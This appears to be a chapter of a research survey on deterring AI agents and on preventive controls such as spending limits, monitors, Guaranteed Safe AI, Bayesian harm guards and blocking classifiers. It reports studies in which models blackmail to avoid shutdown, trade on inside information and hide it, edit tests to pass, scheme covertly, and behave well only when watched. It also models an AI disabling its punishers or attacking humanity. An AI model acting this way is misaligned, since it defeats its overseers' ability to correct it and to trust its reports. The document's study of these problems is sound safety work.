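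*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, RAND, 2026) proposes to deter AI-fuelled conflict by making countries more resilient. If a state could withstand whatever its rival's new AI made possible, the rival would have less to gain from developing that AI first. This reduces the gain in Becker's inequality instead of raising the penalty, so it doesn't depend on anyone detecting a secret project in time.

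## Can an AI system be deterred?

A forger can lose money or freedom, and a state can lose a data centre, but it is less obvious what an AI agent could lose. The payment agent in the first example has no savings and may stop running as soon as it has paid the forged invoice. If nothing that happens the next morning matters to the agent, the accountant's log review can't deter it, however reliably the accountant finds bad payments.

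### What deterrence requires of its target

A threat works only on an actor that can perceive it, weigh its cost and change course to avoid it, as *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) points out. Today's AI agents can do this at least in the sense that they can read a warning and reason about it. But the warning gives an agent a reason to hold back only if three further conditions hold:

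- The agent has a goal that the penalty would set back.
- It thinks somebody is likely enough to catch it.
- It lasts long enough to bear the penalty, or cares about something that does.

Fines and prison fail the first condition for most AI agents. Kolt (2025) notes in *Governing AI Agents* that agents don't value money or personal freedom by default, and that some may not care about their reputation either. Shutdown is more promising because it stops an agent from finishing its work, but it doesn't affect work the agent has already finished. An agent whose only goal is to pay the day's invoices by five o'clock loses nothing if the accountant shuts it down at nine the next morning.

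The third condition is hard to meet because a model isn't a single lasting actor. A developer can run thousands of copies of it at once, and each copy usually stops when its task ends. By the time the accountant reads the log, the copy that paid the forger has stopped running. The company could shut down another copy, but *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that penalizing the wrong AI won't deter the one that did the harm.

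They imagine an AI assistant that offers to speed up a user's home internet, and the user accepts. The assistant starts 17 copies of itself and consults several other companies' models. Three months later the FBI arrives, because some AI in the group had connected the user's home to a defence contractor's network. Several of the agents no longer exist, and nobody can work out which one approved the connection.

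A penalty that falls on other copies could still deter a copy if all of them shared a lasting goal. For example, if every copy wanted the model to stay in use, the threat of withdrawing the model might deter even a copy with a minute left to run. Whether a penalty meets the conditions for deterrence therefore depends heavily on how far into the future the agent's goals extend.

| Penalty | An agent has reason to avoid it if | It has little reason if |
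|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | It still has work to finish | It has finished, or would stop soon anyway |
| Retraining | It wants later copies to keep its present goals | It cares only about the current task |
| Loss of access to a tool or account | It, or a copy it cares about, will need the access again | It has already used the access for what it wanted |

There is some evidence that models can act as if they wanted to avoid shutdown. Arbel and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2025 experiments on "agentic misalignment", in which models attempted blackmail to avoid being shut down. This suggests that shutdown can matter to a model, but it is hardly encouraging for deterrence, because the threat of shutdown prompted the misconduct.

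Retraining can also prevent harm without deterrence. It changes the model's weights so that later copies are less likely to repeat the behaviour, whether or not any copy anticipated the change. However, retraining may not remove the behaviour completely. *Deviant Machines* (2026) compares this to "restrictive deterrence", in which offenders respond to punishment by changing how they offend instead of stopping. It warns that the model may learn to hide the behaviour if a penalty in training is the only sanction, unless developers keep the signals they penalise separate from the ones they monitor.

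Arbel and colleagues propose the "A-corp", a company that people own and AIs run, as a lasting target for penalties. It can hold money and computing power, and it must sign every legal act with a digital certificate. If a court fined an A-corp, the AIs in charge would have fewer resources for their goals, whichever copies were running. They would therefore have reason to share control only with AIs that had the same goals, and badly run A-corps would tend to go bankrupt. But this works only if the AIs have lasting goals that need resources. If they have no goals beyond the current task, the fine deters only the human owner.

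A seller's reputation in an online marketplace is a simpler thing to lose, and it can outlast any one run of a model. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) works out how much harm a perfectly calculating AI seller could do without damaging its score. The harm nearly quadruples if the chance of detecting a false claim drops to 30%. It increases more than fivefold if the rate of false complaints rises from 5% to 20%, because a system that tolerates more false complaints must also tolerate more lies.

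### When the act could disable the punisher

Becker's inequality assumes that the offence leaves the police in place. An AI agent that took over a company's administrator accounts might lock out the very staff who would shut it down. The penalty then counts only if the attempt to disable them fails, so the agent refrains if:

(1 − chance of disabling the punisher) × chance of being caught × penalty > gain

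For the forger, a 20% chance of losing 100 was enough to outweigh a gain of 10. If the act also had a 60% chance of disabling the punisher, the expected penalty would fall from 20 to 8, which is less than the gain. The expected penalty equals the gain when the chance of disabling the punisher is 50%.

A harsher penalty can make up for this only to a point. It would have to exceed 125 if the chance of disabling the punisher was 60%, and 5,000 if the chance was 99%. If the agent was certain to disable the punisher, no penalty would be enough. The calculation also treats the gain as fixed at 10, although an agent that had locked out its supervisors could probably take much more.

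In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, the economist Henry Thompson (2025) uses a similar idea in a simple game. A superintelligence wants zinc that people own. It can buy the zinc or steal it, and people can then punish a theft or let it go. The AI does best by stealing without punishment, second best by buying, and worst by stealing and being punished. It therefore buys if it expects people to punish theft. That expectation is reasonable only if people are able to punish theft and would lose less by doing so than by letting it go. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* argues that people probably could not punish it, because sanctions, lawsuits and even military force might lose their effect once an AI could copy itself and secure its own computing power.

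A threat is also weak if the AI expects the same treatment however it behaves. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that an advanced AI would normally be in this position if its goals differed from those of the company that owns it. An AI that shares 40% of the company's goals is worth much less to the company than a replacement that shares 80%, so the company has good reason to switch off or reprogram the first AI, even if it has done nothing wrong.

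Suppose an AI thinks it has an 80% chance of being shut down even if it behaves. If it misbehaves, it also has a 20% chance of being caught and then certainly shut down. Misconduct therefore raises its risk of shutdown only from 80% to 84%. If shutdown would reduce its utility by 100, the threat reduces its expected utility by just 4, which is less than the 10 it gains from misconduct.

If the same act also has a 60% chance of disabling everyone who could shut the AI down, the AI's risk of shutdown falls from 80% to about 34%, so the prospect of shutdown would give it a reason to act.

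*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models how an AI's patience affects whether it gains from confronting people. In the model, an AI that cares almost as much about the distant future as about the present may gain from confrontation even if the risk of shutdown is tiny. A short-sighted AI doesn't, because confrontation has immediate downsides. This is a problem for deterrence, because an AI that cares enough about its future that shutdown could deter it also has the most reason to resist being shut down.

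Thompson is more hopeful about patience. A patient AI that nobody could punish might still leave people alive and productive, because it would benefit from what they made later. The two models differ mainly in what the AI expects from people. Patience makes the AI more dangerous if it expects them to switch it off, but restrains it if it expects them to keep producing things it wants. Even in Thompson's model, people might have to live under an AI that took part of everything they made.

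Most of today's agents have little chance of disabling a whole company's staff, so the ordinary inequality is a reasonable starting point for them. Researchers can test whether models respond to the chance of being caught.

### Experiments on the risk of being caught

In an experiment published in 2023, Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn had GPT-4 act as a stock trader under pressure to perform. It made an illegal insider trade and hid the reason from its manager. Strict instructions against such conduct reduced the deception but didn't eliminate it.

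Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, tested newer models with an explicit warning about detection. They wrote 20 small programming tasks, each with five tests, one of which contradicted the written specification, so no honest solution could pass all five. They told the agents to follow the specification and leave the test file alone, but they also said that a task would be accepted when every test passed. In half the runs, they added that a human auditor would review every change to a file. They counted it as cheating if an agent edited the test file or wrote code to satisfy the faulty test.

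| Model | Cheated without the auditor notice | Cheated with it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97% | 75% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 67% | 63% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 68% | 70% |
| Kimi K3 | 95% | 43% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100% | 100% |

The notice had a clear effect only on Kimi and GPT-5.6. Ozer and Nti had planned to test its effect on the first five models together, and that effect was not statistically significant after they corrected for multiple tests. They added Kimi and Gemini later, so the results for individual models are exploratory. The notice did not mention a penalty, so the experiment measures only the effect of expecting a review.

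The models' statements about punishment were a poor guide to how they reacted to the auditor notice. In a separate set of workplace dilemmas, Ozer and Nti asked models to imagine having human impulses. GPT-5.6 gave moral reasons for 88 of its 100 refusals to take a shortcut, and never relied on the fear of being caught. DeepSeek relied mainly on that fear, or on worry about its standing, in 17 refusals, and Qwen did so in 36. Yet in the programming tasks, the notice affected GPT-5.6 and made no clear difference to the other two.

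Clearer instructions reduced cheating more than the auditor did. When Ozer and Nti added that the specification took priority, and that an agent could leave the faulty test failing and report the conflict, none of the seven models cheated in 280 runs. Some of the earlier cheating may therefore have come from agents guessing what the user wanted most. A company whose agents cheat in this way should probably clarify its instructions before adding an auditor.

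Warnings had even less effect on the older models that Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *SchemeArena*, tested. They gave five models ordinary office tasks along with a long-term goal, such as making sure the company kept using them, and a light hint to pursue it. They counted a model as scheming if it pursued such a goal covertly. Telling the models that somebody was monitoring their actions, but not their reasoning, was followed by slightly more scheming in three of them:

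- o4-mini rose from 77% to 82%.
- o1 rose from 71% to 76%.
- Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose from 63% to 69%.

Two Qwen models schemed almost every time regardless. Telling the models that their reasoning was monitored too made little difference.

With at most 400 scenarios, chance could explain a rise of five or six points in any one model, though the rate rose in all three. Ruan and colleagues suggest that the warning may have made the models plan more deliberately. They kept only scenarios in which at least one model had schemed, so the rates are much higher than we should expect in ordinary use.

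Warning models that they are being observed doesn't seem to make them more candid either. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) placed hints in questions and checked whether models mentioned them in their reasoning. Models mentioned the hints 20.7% of the time normally and 21.8% of the time when told that somebody was observing their reasoning, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### When a weak penalty is worse than none

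Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, varied both the chance of detection and the penalty. They had twelve models act as a company's purchasing assistant and choose a supplier of toner cartridges. An environmental regulation required a certified supplier. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one charged $2,800, so breaking the rule saved $2,400.

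Some prompts mentioned no penalty. Others described an audit as "unlikely" with a fine of $2,400, "possible" with a fine of $4,800, or "likely" with a fine of $7,200. For a company that cared only about money, the $2,400 fine would never make compliance cheaper, because even if an audit were certain, the fine would only equal the saving from not complying. The $4,800 fine would make compliance cheaper if the chance of an audit was above one half, and the $7,200 fine would if the chance was above one third.

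When the prompt mentioned no penalty, Gemini 3 Flash followed a firmly worded rule every time. It complied only 34% of the time when the prompt mentioned a small, unlikely fine, and 100% of the time when the fine was large and likely. With a more neutrally worded rule, the small fine cut Kimi K2.5's compliance from 93% to 40%. Other models hardly reacted. GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen 3.5 Flash obeyed the firm rule every time, with or without the small fine.

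Okamoto and colleagues compare this to a study of daycare centres, where parents collected their children late more often after the centres introduced a fine. Parents apparently began to see lateness as something they could pay for, rather than as breaking a rule. Okamoto and colleagues recommend leaving the size of the penalty out of the instructions for models that react this way.

Examples of enforcement could be more persuasive than the stated odds. Grok 4.1 Fast's compliance under a small fine rose from 8% to 92% when the prompt said that another company had been fined. In Nagin's review, visible policing had a similar effect on people.

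Each figure for a single condition comes from at most 25 runs, so it is approximate. The chance of an audit and the size of the fine also rose together, so the experiment can't show which mattered more.

In this experiment, the company would have paid the fine, and the models weighed it on the company's behalf. They could do this without savings, a long life or any fear of punishment. A government may therefore be able to influence AI agents by threatening the firms that use them, even if nobody can threaten the agents themselves. But an agent may also break a rule for its employer whenever the fine looks small.

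### Refraining, or behaving while watched

A company can't tell from Kimi's improvement under the auditor notice how the model will behave when it thinks nobody is looking. Most of the value of deterrence comes from uncertainty, because an actor that doesn't know which of its acts somebody will check has a reason to behave well in all of them.

Suppose a company audits one in five of an AI agent's tasks, and misconduct brings the agent a gain of 10 but a penalty of 100 if an audit catches it. If the agent can't tell which tasks the company will audit, the expected penalty is 20 on every task, which exceeds the gain, so it always refrains. If it can tell, the expected penalty is 100 on audited tasks and zero on the rest, so it misbehaves only on the four in five tasks that aren't audited, and the audits find no misconduct.

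*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) found signs of a related problem in versions of OpenAI's o3 model. During training, an automated grader scores a model's work, and the model learns to do whatever scores well. A model that pursues high scores can look exactly like one that pursues its developers' goals, as long as the grader rewards the right things.

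To tell them apart, the researchers trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and in the other these preferences were reversed. The researchers used documents instead of a simple instruction because a model might disbelieve the instruction or recognise it as a test. They then gave each copy a programming task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

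| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke it when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 percentage points to 78. These versions came from a training run aimed at capabilities, without safety training, so the figures don't apply to the o3 that OpenAI released. But the increase shows that training can make a model much more sensitive to its estimate of the grader's preferences.

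A supervisor who saw only the 9% would think the late version was fairly honest. Højmark and colleagues warn that such honesty may lapse when the model has no grader to please. If the model was pleasing the grader to protect some other goal, it would also have no reason to continue once the grader could no longer affect that goal. This is another case of the extended inequality, because a punisher who has lost power no longer deters.

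Being watched doesn't always improve behaviour. *Deviant Machines* reports that Claude Mythos 5 was more candid when told that nobody was observing it. The two Claude models that never cheated in Ozer and Nti's tasks are a better sign, because they behaved the same with and without the auditor notice. Perhaps they weren't inclined to cheat and needed no deterrent, but they might also have suspected a test in both conditions.

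### Rewards and agreements instead of threats

If threats are unreliable, people could try to make good behaviour more attractive to AIs. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith recommends this in an essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, partly because he thinks threatening AIs would be wrong and dangerous. AIs may have interests that matter morally, and their makers give them no way to decline the work. He also fears a future in which powerful agents commit themselves to making things worse for one another, which he considers one of the worst possible outcomes. He doesn't count retraining a model after bad behaviour as a threat, unless developers do it mainly because the AI would dislike it.

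Salib and Goldstein argue for rewards on the grounds of human safety. They think people and advanced AIs could end up in a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides would be better off at peace but each has reason to strike first. They propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations already can.

Suppose an AI's attack on humanity has a 60% chance of success, and success is worth 100 to the AI, so the attack is worth 60. If peace means that its owner will soon replace it, peace is worth nothing, and the AI attacks. If it can instead earn 5 a year from trade for 20 years, peace is worth 100, and the AI does better by not attacking.

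To discourage war between AIs and humans, Salib and Goldstein rely on many small bargains, such as computing power in exchange for a cure for a disease. Each bargain leaves both sides slightly better off and gives them more to lose from a war. A contract not to destroy each other wouldn't work, because after a breach the side that was destroyed couldn't sue. Salib and Goldstein also doubt that a right not to be shut down would be enough by itself, because people couldn't credibly promise to respect it as AIs became more capable, and the right would benefit AIs only at people's expense.

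This argument assumes that people will still have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein reply that even an AI that was better than people at everything might gain by trading with them, because it could then spend its time on more valuable work, just as a surgeon who types faster than any secretary may still hire one to have more time for surgery.

Carlsmith sees several other obstacles:

- **Power.** An AI that could easily take over might get more by seizing everything than by accepting any offer. In the example above, if success became certain and was worth 200, trade worth 100 would no longer keep the peace.
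- **Unknown wants.** People may not know what a misaligned AI values. A developer could save a copy of the model and pay it later, once researchers had better ways to find out.
- **Trust.** Researchers sometimes test models with false offers, so a model may doubt a real one. A developer could set up a channel that it never used for deception.
- **Cost.** An AI might want a large share of the world's resources, or a rival group of AIs might outbid the developer. Rewards are cheapest if a small amount satisfies most of what the AI wants.

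A company would also find it hard to reward only the AIs that deserve it. Suppose an agent has only a 5% chance of being caught, and its expected penalty for misconduct is 5 while its gain is 10. A reward of 6 for refraining would make misconduct the worse choice. But if the company pays every agent it hasn't caught, an offender still collects the reward 95% of the time, so the reward adds only 0.3 to the expected penalty.

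Carlsmith suggests rewarding AIs for actions that people can verify, such as reporting their own hidden goals or another AI's sabotage, with evidence. Legal protections for all AIs might also work, because an AI that overthrew the legal order would lose them. He is most optimistic about rewarding AIs that are too weak to seize power, whose help could make later systems safer.

Giving AIs something to lose can also backfire. Kolt warns that an agent that valued its own money might put it ahead of its user's interests, and one that valued its freedom might resist shutdown. *Against Coercion* (2026) proposes giving AIs inalienable ownership of their weights and the computing power they need. The paper accepts that a superintelligence with these rights might have less reason to cooperate, but expects it to stay loyal, partly because the agreement would also protect it from other AIs. That depends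 on the agreement remaining strong enough to protect it.

Rights could also obstruct safety work. *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood* (2023) points out that if an AI had full human rights, even testing its safety in an invented situation might violate them. But refusing rights to an AI that deserved them would mean treating a person as disposable property, and people may have to choose before they know whether their AI deserves rights.

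*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that AIs could have rights and still be shut down, despite some critics' fear that rights would make this illegal. It argues that the law already balances rights against one another, and that with due process a shutdown procedure could be at least as safe as it would be if AIs had no rights. Because a hearing could take weeks and an agent can delete a database in seconds, people would have to be able to switch the agent off before holding the hearing.

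## What can a preventive control enforce, and what does it cost?

Deterrence fails with an AI agent that has nothing to lose. A preventive control can still stop such an agent from making a forbidden payment, for example, because it doesn't depend on the agent fearing the consequences. But somebody has to decide in advance which actions to stop, and the control usually stops some legitimate work too.

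### Five controls on the payment agent

The company that received the forged €40,000 invoice could protect itself in at least five ways.

| Control | What it does to the forged invoice | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld permission | The agent can't make payments at all | A person may pay the invoice instead |
| Network isolation | The agent can reach the accounting system but no outside server | The agent can still corrupt the company's own accounts |
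| Spending limit of €5,000 a day | The bank refuses the payment | The forger can send smaller invoices |
| Two-person approval | Two employees must confirm the payment | Both may confirm it without checking |
| Blocking review | A second AI model reads the request and refuses it if it looks fraudulent | The forgery may fool the model, or the model may refuse an honest payment |

A computer can apply the first three controls without judging whether a payment is honest. It only has to check who is asking, where the data is going or how much the agent has already spent that day. The bank refuses a payment over the limit however convincing the forged email is. Approval and blocking review depend on somebody or something recognising the fraud, so a good enough forgery can get past them.

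Manheim and Homewood observe that control needs either limits set in advance or human judgement at the time. Engineers use preset limits for devices such as fuel injector pumps, which work too fast for anyone to supervise. Such limits are harder to write for an agent that might do almost anything in an office.

A spending limit caps the loss from fraud but doesn't prevent it, so the company still relies on detection. If the limit is €5,000 a day, a forger can take at most €5,000 before being caught when the accountant checks payments at the end of every day, and at most €35,000 when the accountant checks once a week.

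Two-person approval helps only if the two people check separately. If each misses one forgery in five and their mistakes are independent, both will miss 4% of forgeries, compared with 20% if the second employee confirms whatever the first has confirmed. Manheim and Homewood warn that some organisations add a person to an automated process only to meet a formal requirement, without designing the process to respect that person's judgement.

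Fixed limits are also useless if the agent can change them. In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) treat an agent's language model like an untrusted user of a computer, whose requests the operating system must check. They examined four popular open-source agents that run on a user's own machine. All four fed trusted and untrusted text into the same context and controlled access to files with the same privileges they used to process incoming text. Pirch and colleagues conclude that established operating-system techniques could fix many of the faults, though some of what these agents can do is insecure by design. This is a good reason to set the payment agent's spending limit at the bank instead of in the agent's own software.

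### Which rules can a monitor enforce by halting an agent?

No software, however good, can enforce every rule by watching an agent and stopping it. Fred Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) studies mechanisms that observe a program's steps and halt it when it is about to break a rule. Firewalls and most operating system protections work this way. Schneider proved that such mechanisms can enforce only what computer scientists call safety properties, which are rules that some definite bad thing never happens.

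A rule is a safety property if every run that breaks it does so at an identifiable step, after which nothing the program does can undo the violation. More exactly, for any run that breaks the rule, there must be a number *i* such that every possible run with the same first *i* steps also breaks it.

This is because the mechanism has access only to what the program has done so far, not to what it will do later or would have done in other circumstances.

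Schneider's example of an enforceable rule is that a program must never send a message after reading a file. The mechanism needs to record only whether the program has read a file. It allows everything until the program reads one, then halts the program at the first attempt to send. The same kind of mechanism can enforce a rule that the payment agent must never pay a new account before a person has confirmed that account, but it has to store a list of confirmed accounts.

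A rule that the agent must eventually pay every genuine invoice is not a safety property. If an invoice is unpaid on Tuesday, the agent may still pay it on Wednesday, so there is no step at which the agent has definitely broken the rule, and halting it would not get the supplier paid.

A 30-day deadline would turn this into a safety property, because an invoice still unpaid on day 31 has missed it. But the mechanism couldn't enforce the deadline by halting the agent, since the days would keep passing. Schneider makes the same point about guaranteeing users access to a resource within a fixed number of seconds. A mechanism that can act for itself can enforce more rules than one that can only halt a program. For example, it could pay the invoice on day 30. But it would then need the power to make payments, which a forger could also try to exploit.

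Secrecy causes a different problem, because the agent can leak information without any single message breaking the rule. Suppose the company wants nobody outside to learn from the agent's messages whether the company made a profit. The agent could leak this by sending its weekly newsletter at 9:00 after a profitable week and at 9:05 after a bad one. To see the leak, somebody would have to compare when the agent sent the newsletter with when it would have sent it if the profits had been different.

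The company can enforce a stricter rule instead, such as forbidding the agent to send anything outside after it has read the accounts. This would stop the newsletter leak but also block harmless messages. Schneider points out that forbidding extra behaviour never breaks a rule of the enforceable kind. A mechanism that stopped the agent from doing anything would satisfy every such rule, so the difficulty is keeping the agent safe while letting it do useful work.

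Even an enforceable rule works in practice only if the mechanism can stop the program, the program cannot tamper with the mechanism, and the definition of "send" includes every way of sending. The definition was too narrow in the case of McCann's agent, which leaked data through its browser while a filter checked its email.

The company most wants its agent never to pay a forger. Such a payment happens at a definite moment, but the agent's steps don't show who owns the account, so the company can't enforce this rule directly. It can enforce a substitute, such as holding all payments to new accounts, or try to predict which payments will do harm.

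### Guaranteed Safe AI

The most ambitious proposals for AI guards rely on prediction. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a family of designs in which a powerful AI can't act on the world directly. Every output first has to pass a check with three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically what would happen as a result of the output
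- a safety specification, which says which results are acceptable
- a verifier, which proves that the output meets the specification according to the world model, or puts an upper limit on the chance that it doesn't.

For the payment agent, the specification might require the chance of paying somebody the company doesn't owe to stay below one in a million. The world model would have to cover how suppliers, banks and forgers behave.

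The best argument for this approach is that nobody has to trust the AI. The check applies to the output, so the AI's goals and inner workings don't matter if the world model and specification are right. Testing gives weaker assurance, because testers can miss a fault and a clever AI may behave well only during tests. Dalrymple and colleagues note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of release. They also compare AI to bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and the failure rate fell below 0.4% per decade once engineers understood the theory better.

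A guarantee of this kind is only as good as the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model has at most a chance *ε* of being wrong at each step, a plan of *n* steps that is safe according to the model is safe in reality with a probability of at least (1 − *ε*)^*n*. If *ε* is 0.1%, this minimum is 90% for a plan of 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000. One remedy they suggest is to approve the AI for a limited period, after which it must pass the check again or shut down safely.

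In a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular tool for testing software, objects that this only moves the problem "around a bit", because somebody still has to show that the world model matches the world. One proposal would make DNA synthesis machines prove that the DNA they produce is safe for humans, which he thinks would need something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. A machine that only has to refuse sequences on a list of known pathogens would be much easier to verify, but it wouldn't refuse a new pathogen.

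Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. Regulators and the public can then challenge those assumptions. This is an advantage over relying on a developer's intuition, although an explicit assumption can still be false.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* adds that the model doesn't have to be exact. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be correct without predicting the exact temperature. But an overly cautious model can make a control too restrictive. For example, a payment model might correctly predict only that any new account could belong to a thief. A verifier using that model would have to refuse every payment to a new account, which the company could do without a model.

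The same reply recommends a monitor that compares what happens with what the model predicted, and switches to a more cautious backup system if they differ. Part of the guarantee then depends on detection, which works only if the difference shows up before the harm does. That might happen with a drifting temperature, but not when the first sign of an error is a payment to a thief.

Dalrymple's research programme, funded by the British government research agency ARIA, has moved towards narrower targets. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that the agency stopped funding the development of specialised AI for this work because general models were improving faster than expected. Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids and water systems. A firewall is a sensible place to start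 because it's much easier to specify which data may pass through a connection than to specify everything that could harm a person. By 2026, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the programme was focusing on tools for mathematical assurance and on cybersecurity.

The verifier is also becoming easier to build. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how AI produced a computer-checked proof of a theorem that mathematicians had expected to spend years formalising. This strengthens Dalrymple's case where the obstacle is finding proofs. It doesn't answer Hatfield-Dodds's objection, because proving a theorem about whole numbers doesn't require a model of real-world systems such as banks or microbes.

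### Estimating harm when nobody knows the right theory

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, try to reduce the dependence on a single world model by considering several theories of the world. They assume that one theory is right, but nobody knows which. Averaging the theories' predictions may underestimate the danger if most of them wrongly predict that an action is safe. Using the highest estimate of harm never underestimates the danger, but it may block almost every action.

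They propose to follow the most worried member whose theory is still plausible. Here is a simplified version for a payment to a supplier's new account:

| Theory | Plausibility given the evidence | Chance of fraud if the theory is right |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier has changed banks | 90% | 1% |
| Another firm now collects the supplier's payments | 9% | 20% |
| A criminal controls the supplier's email | 1% | 90% |

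The average chance of fraud, weighted by plausibility, is 3.6%. A guard that refused payments with more than a 5% chance of fraud would allow this one if it used the average.

The cautious guard ranks the theories from most to least plausible. It keeps a theory if its plausibility is at least a fraction *α* of the combined plausibility of that theory and all those ranked above it. It then uses the highest chance of harm among the theories it has kept:

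- If *α* is 50%, it keeps only the first theory and estimates a 1% chance of fraud.
- If *α* is 5%, it keeps the first two and estimates 20%.
- If *α* is 0.4%, it keeps all three and estimates 90%.

The theorem shows how small *α* must be. Let *δ* be the risk of error the company will accept, and let *P* be the plausibility of the true theory before any evidence came in. If *α* is less than *δ* × *P*, the true chance of harm never exceeds the guard's estimate, however long the system runs, with probability at least 1 − *δ*. Suppose the company wants to be 95% sure and gave each theory at least a 10% chance at the start. Then *α* must be below 0.5%, so the guard has to keep the theory about the criminal, and it refuses the payment.

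Considering more theories makes the guard more cautious. If the company started with 1,000 equally plausible theories, *α* would have to be below 0.005%.

The result doesn't require observations to be independent of one another. This is important because an agent's own actions affect what it sees next. But it does assume that:

- the true theory is on the list, which may be infinite but must be countable, and started with a plausibility above zero
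- harm is a yes-or-no event to which every theory assigns a chance
- the system can calculate the plausibilities correctly, whereas a real one would have to approximate them.

Bengio and colleagues tested the guard in a simple game. An agent chose among ten options for up to 25 rounds and tried to earn a high reward, but a reward above a certain level caused an explosion that ended the game. With a very small *α*, the guard rejected almost every choice, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With *α* close to 1, the guard rarely intervened and the agent often died. At values in between, the guard performed sometimes slightly better and sometimes slightly worse than one that used the average.

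The game also showed that a seemingly strict limit on the risk of each action can be loose over a long task. A guard that used the true theory and allowed up to a 10% chance of harm per action still let the agent die often. If every action carried a 10% risk, the agent would have a 93% chance of dying within 25 rounds.

### Does the bound assume what it should prove?

*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a critical note on the theorem, focuses on the assumption that the true theory is on the list, since the bound guarantees nothing if it is missing. Checking this assumption for an AI that works in the open world would require showing that its theories describe the world well enough to predict harm. The note argues that this requirement restates the safety problem the bound was meant to solve.

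The criticism holds for novel attacks. If none of the company's theories allows for a criminal who controls both the supplier's email and its phone line, the guard may approve the payment however cautious it is. But the theorem is still useful because the company only needs to have the true theory on its list, without knowing which one it is. In a narrow field such as invoice payments, a company might plausibly list most of the ways things go wrong.

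Bengio and colleagues partly address the case where the true theory is missing. With enough independent observations, the system comes to favour the theories closest to the truth. The bound still isn't guaranteed, because a theory can predict ordinary payments very well and be wrong about rare frauds. They also say that stopping an agent from learning to exploit errors in the guard's estimates is an open problem.

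*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) continues this line of work by bounding the chance that training produces an unsafe predictor. Its guard withholds any output that would raise the odds of harm too much compared with doing nothing. For an agent, doing nothing may be dangerous, so the guard needs a cautious default action. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of a software patch, which might repair a weakness, interrupt an essential service or introduce a new weakness. Refusing the patch avoids the risks of an interruption and a new weakness, but leaves the original weakness open to attackers.

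### Ten thousand wrongful blocks

Any control that has to judge actions will sometimes block harmless ones, and these mistakes can outnumber the correct blocks when harmful actions are rare. Suppose a company's agents take 10 million actions a day, of which 10 are harmful. A review blocks 99% of the harmful actions and 0.1% of the harmless ones.

| | Harmful actions | Harmless actions |
|---|---|---|
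| Blocked | 9.9 | About 10,000 |
| Allowed | 0.1 | About 9,990,000 |

Only about one in 1,000 blocked actions is harmful. Catching every harmful action would barely change that proportion. For half the blocks to be correct, the review could flag no more than about one in a million harmless actions.

Whether 10,000 wrongful blocks a day are too many depends on what they cost and what harm the control prevents. If checking each one takes an employee five minutes and costs €3, the company needs about 100 people and spends €30,000 a day, or roughly €3,000 for each harmful action it stops. That is well worth spending to stop an irrecoverable €40,000 payment, but far too much to stop a rude email.

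The company could send the flagged actions to a second, more careful check before involving anyone. If that check also catches 99% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, about 100 harmless actions would still be blocked, along with 9.8 harmful ones. This assumes that the two checks make independent mistakes, but two similar AI models might well both wrongly flag the same unusual, legitimate payment.

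Wrongful blocks disrupt long tasks most. If each harmless action has an independent 0.1% chance of being blocked, a task of 1,000 actions has a 63% chance of at least one interruption. Delayed review would produce just as many false alarms, but the agent could keep working while somebody checked them. Delayed review is therefore attractive where the company can repair the harm, and it also lets the company see what a suspicious action did.

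### What blocking classifiers cost to run

Anthropic's classifiers block dangerous conversations with its Claude models and are meant to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Anthropic reported that the 2025 version needed 23.7% more computing power and increased the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. In another 2025 experiment, the company estimated that using a small Claude model to filter a larger one would add about 25% to the cost of running the larger model.

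The next version added much less computation, about 1% according to Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers*. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that the system refused 0.05% of real traffic. At 10 million requests a day, that would be 5,000 refusals a day.

Most of the saving comes from checking in two stages. A simple probe reads the numbers that Claude already computes while it works, so running it on every conversation takes very little extra computation. Only suspicious conversations go to a more powerful classifier. In more than 1,700 hours of attempted attacks, no attack got answers to all eight test questions that were as detailed as an unprotected model's, though an attack could have succeeded on some of the questions.

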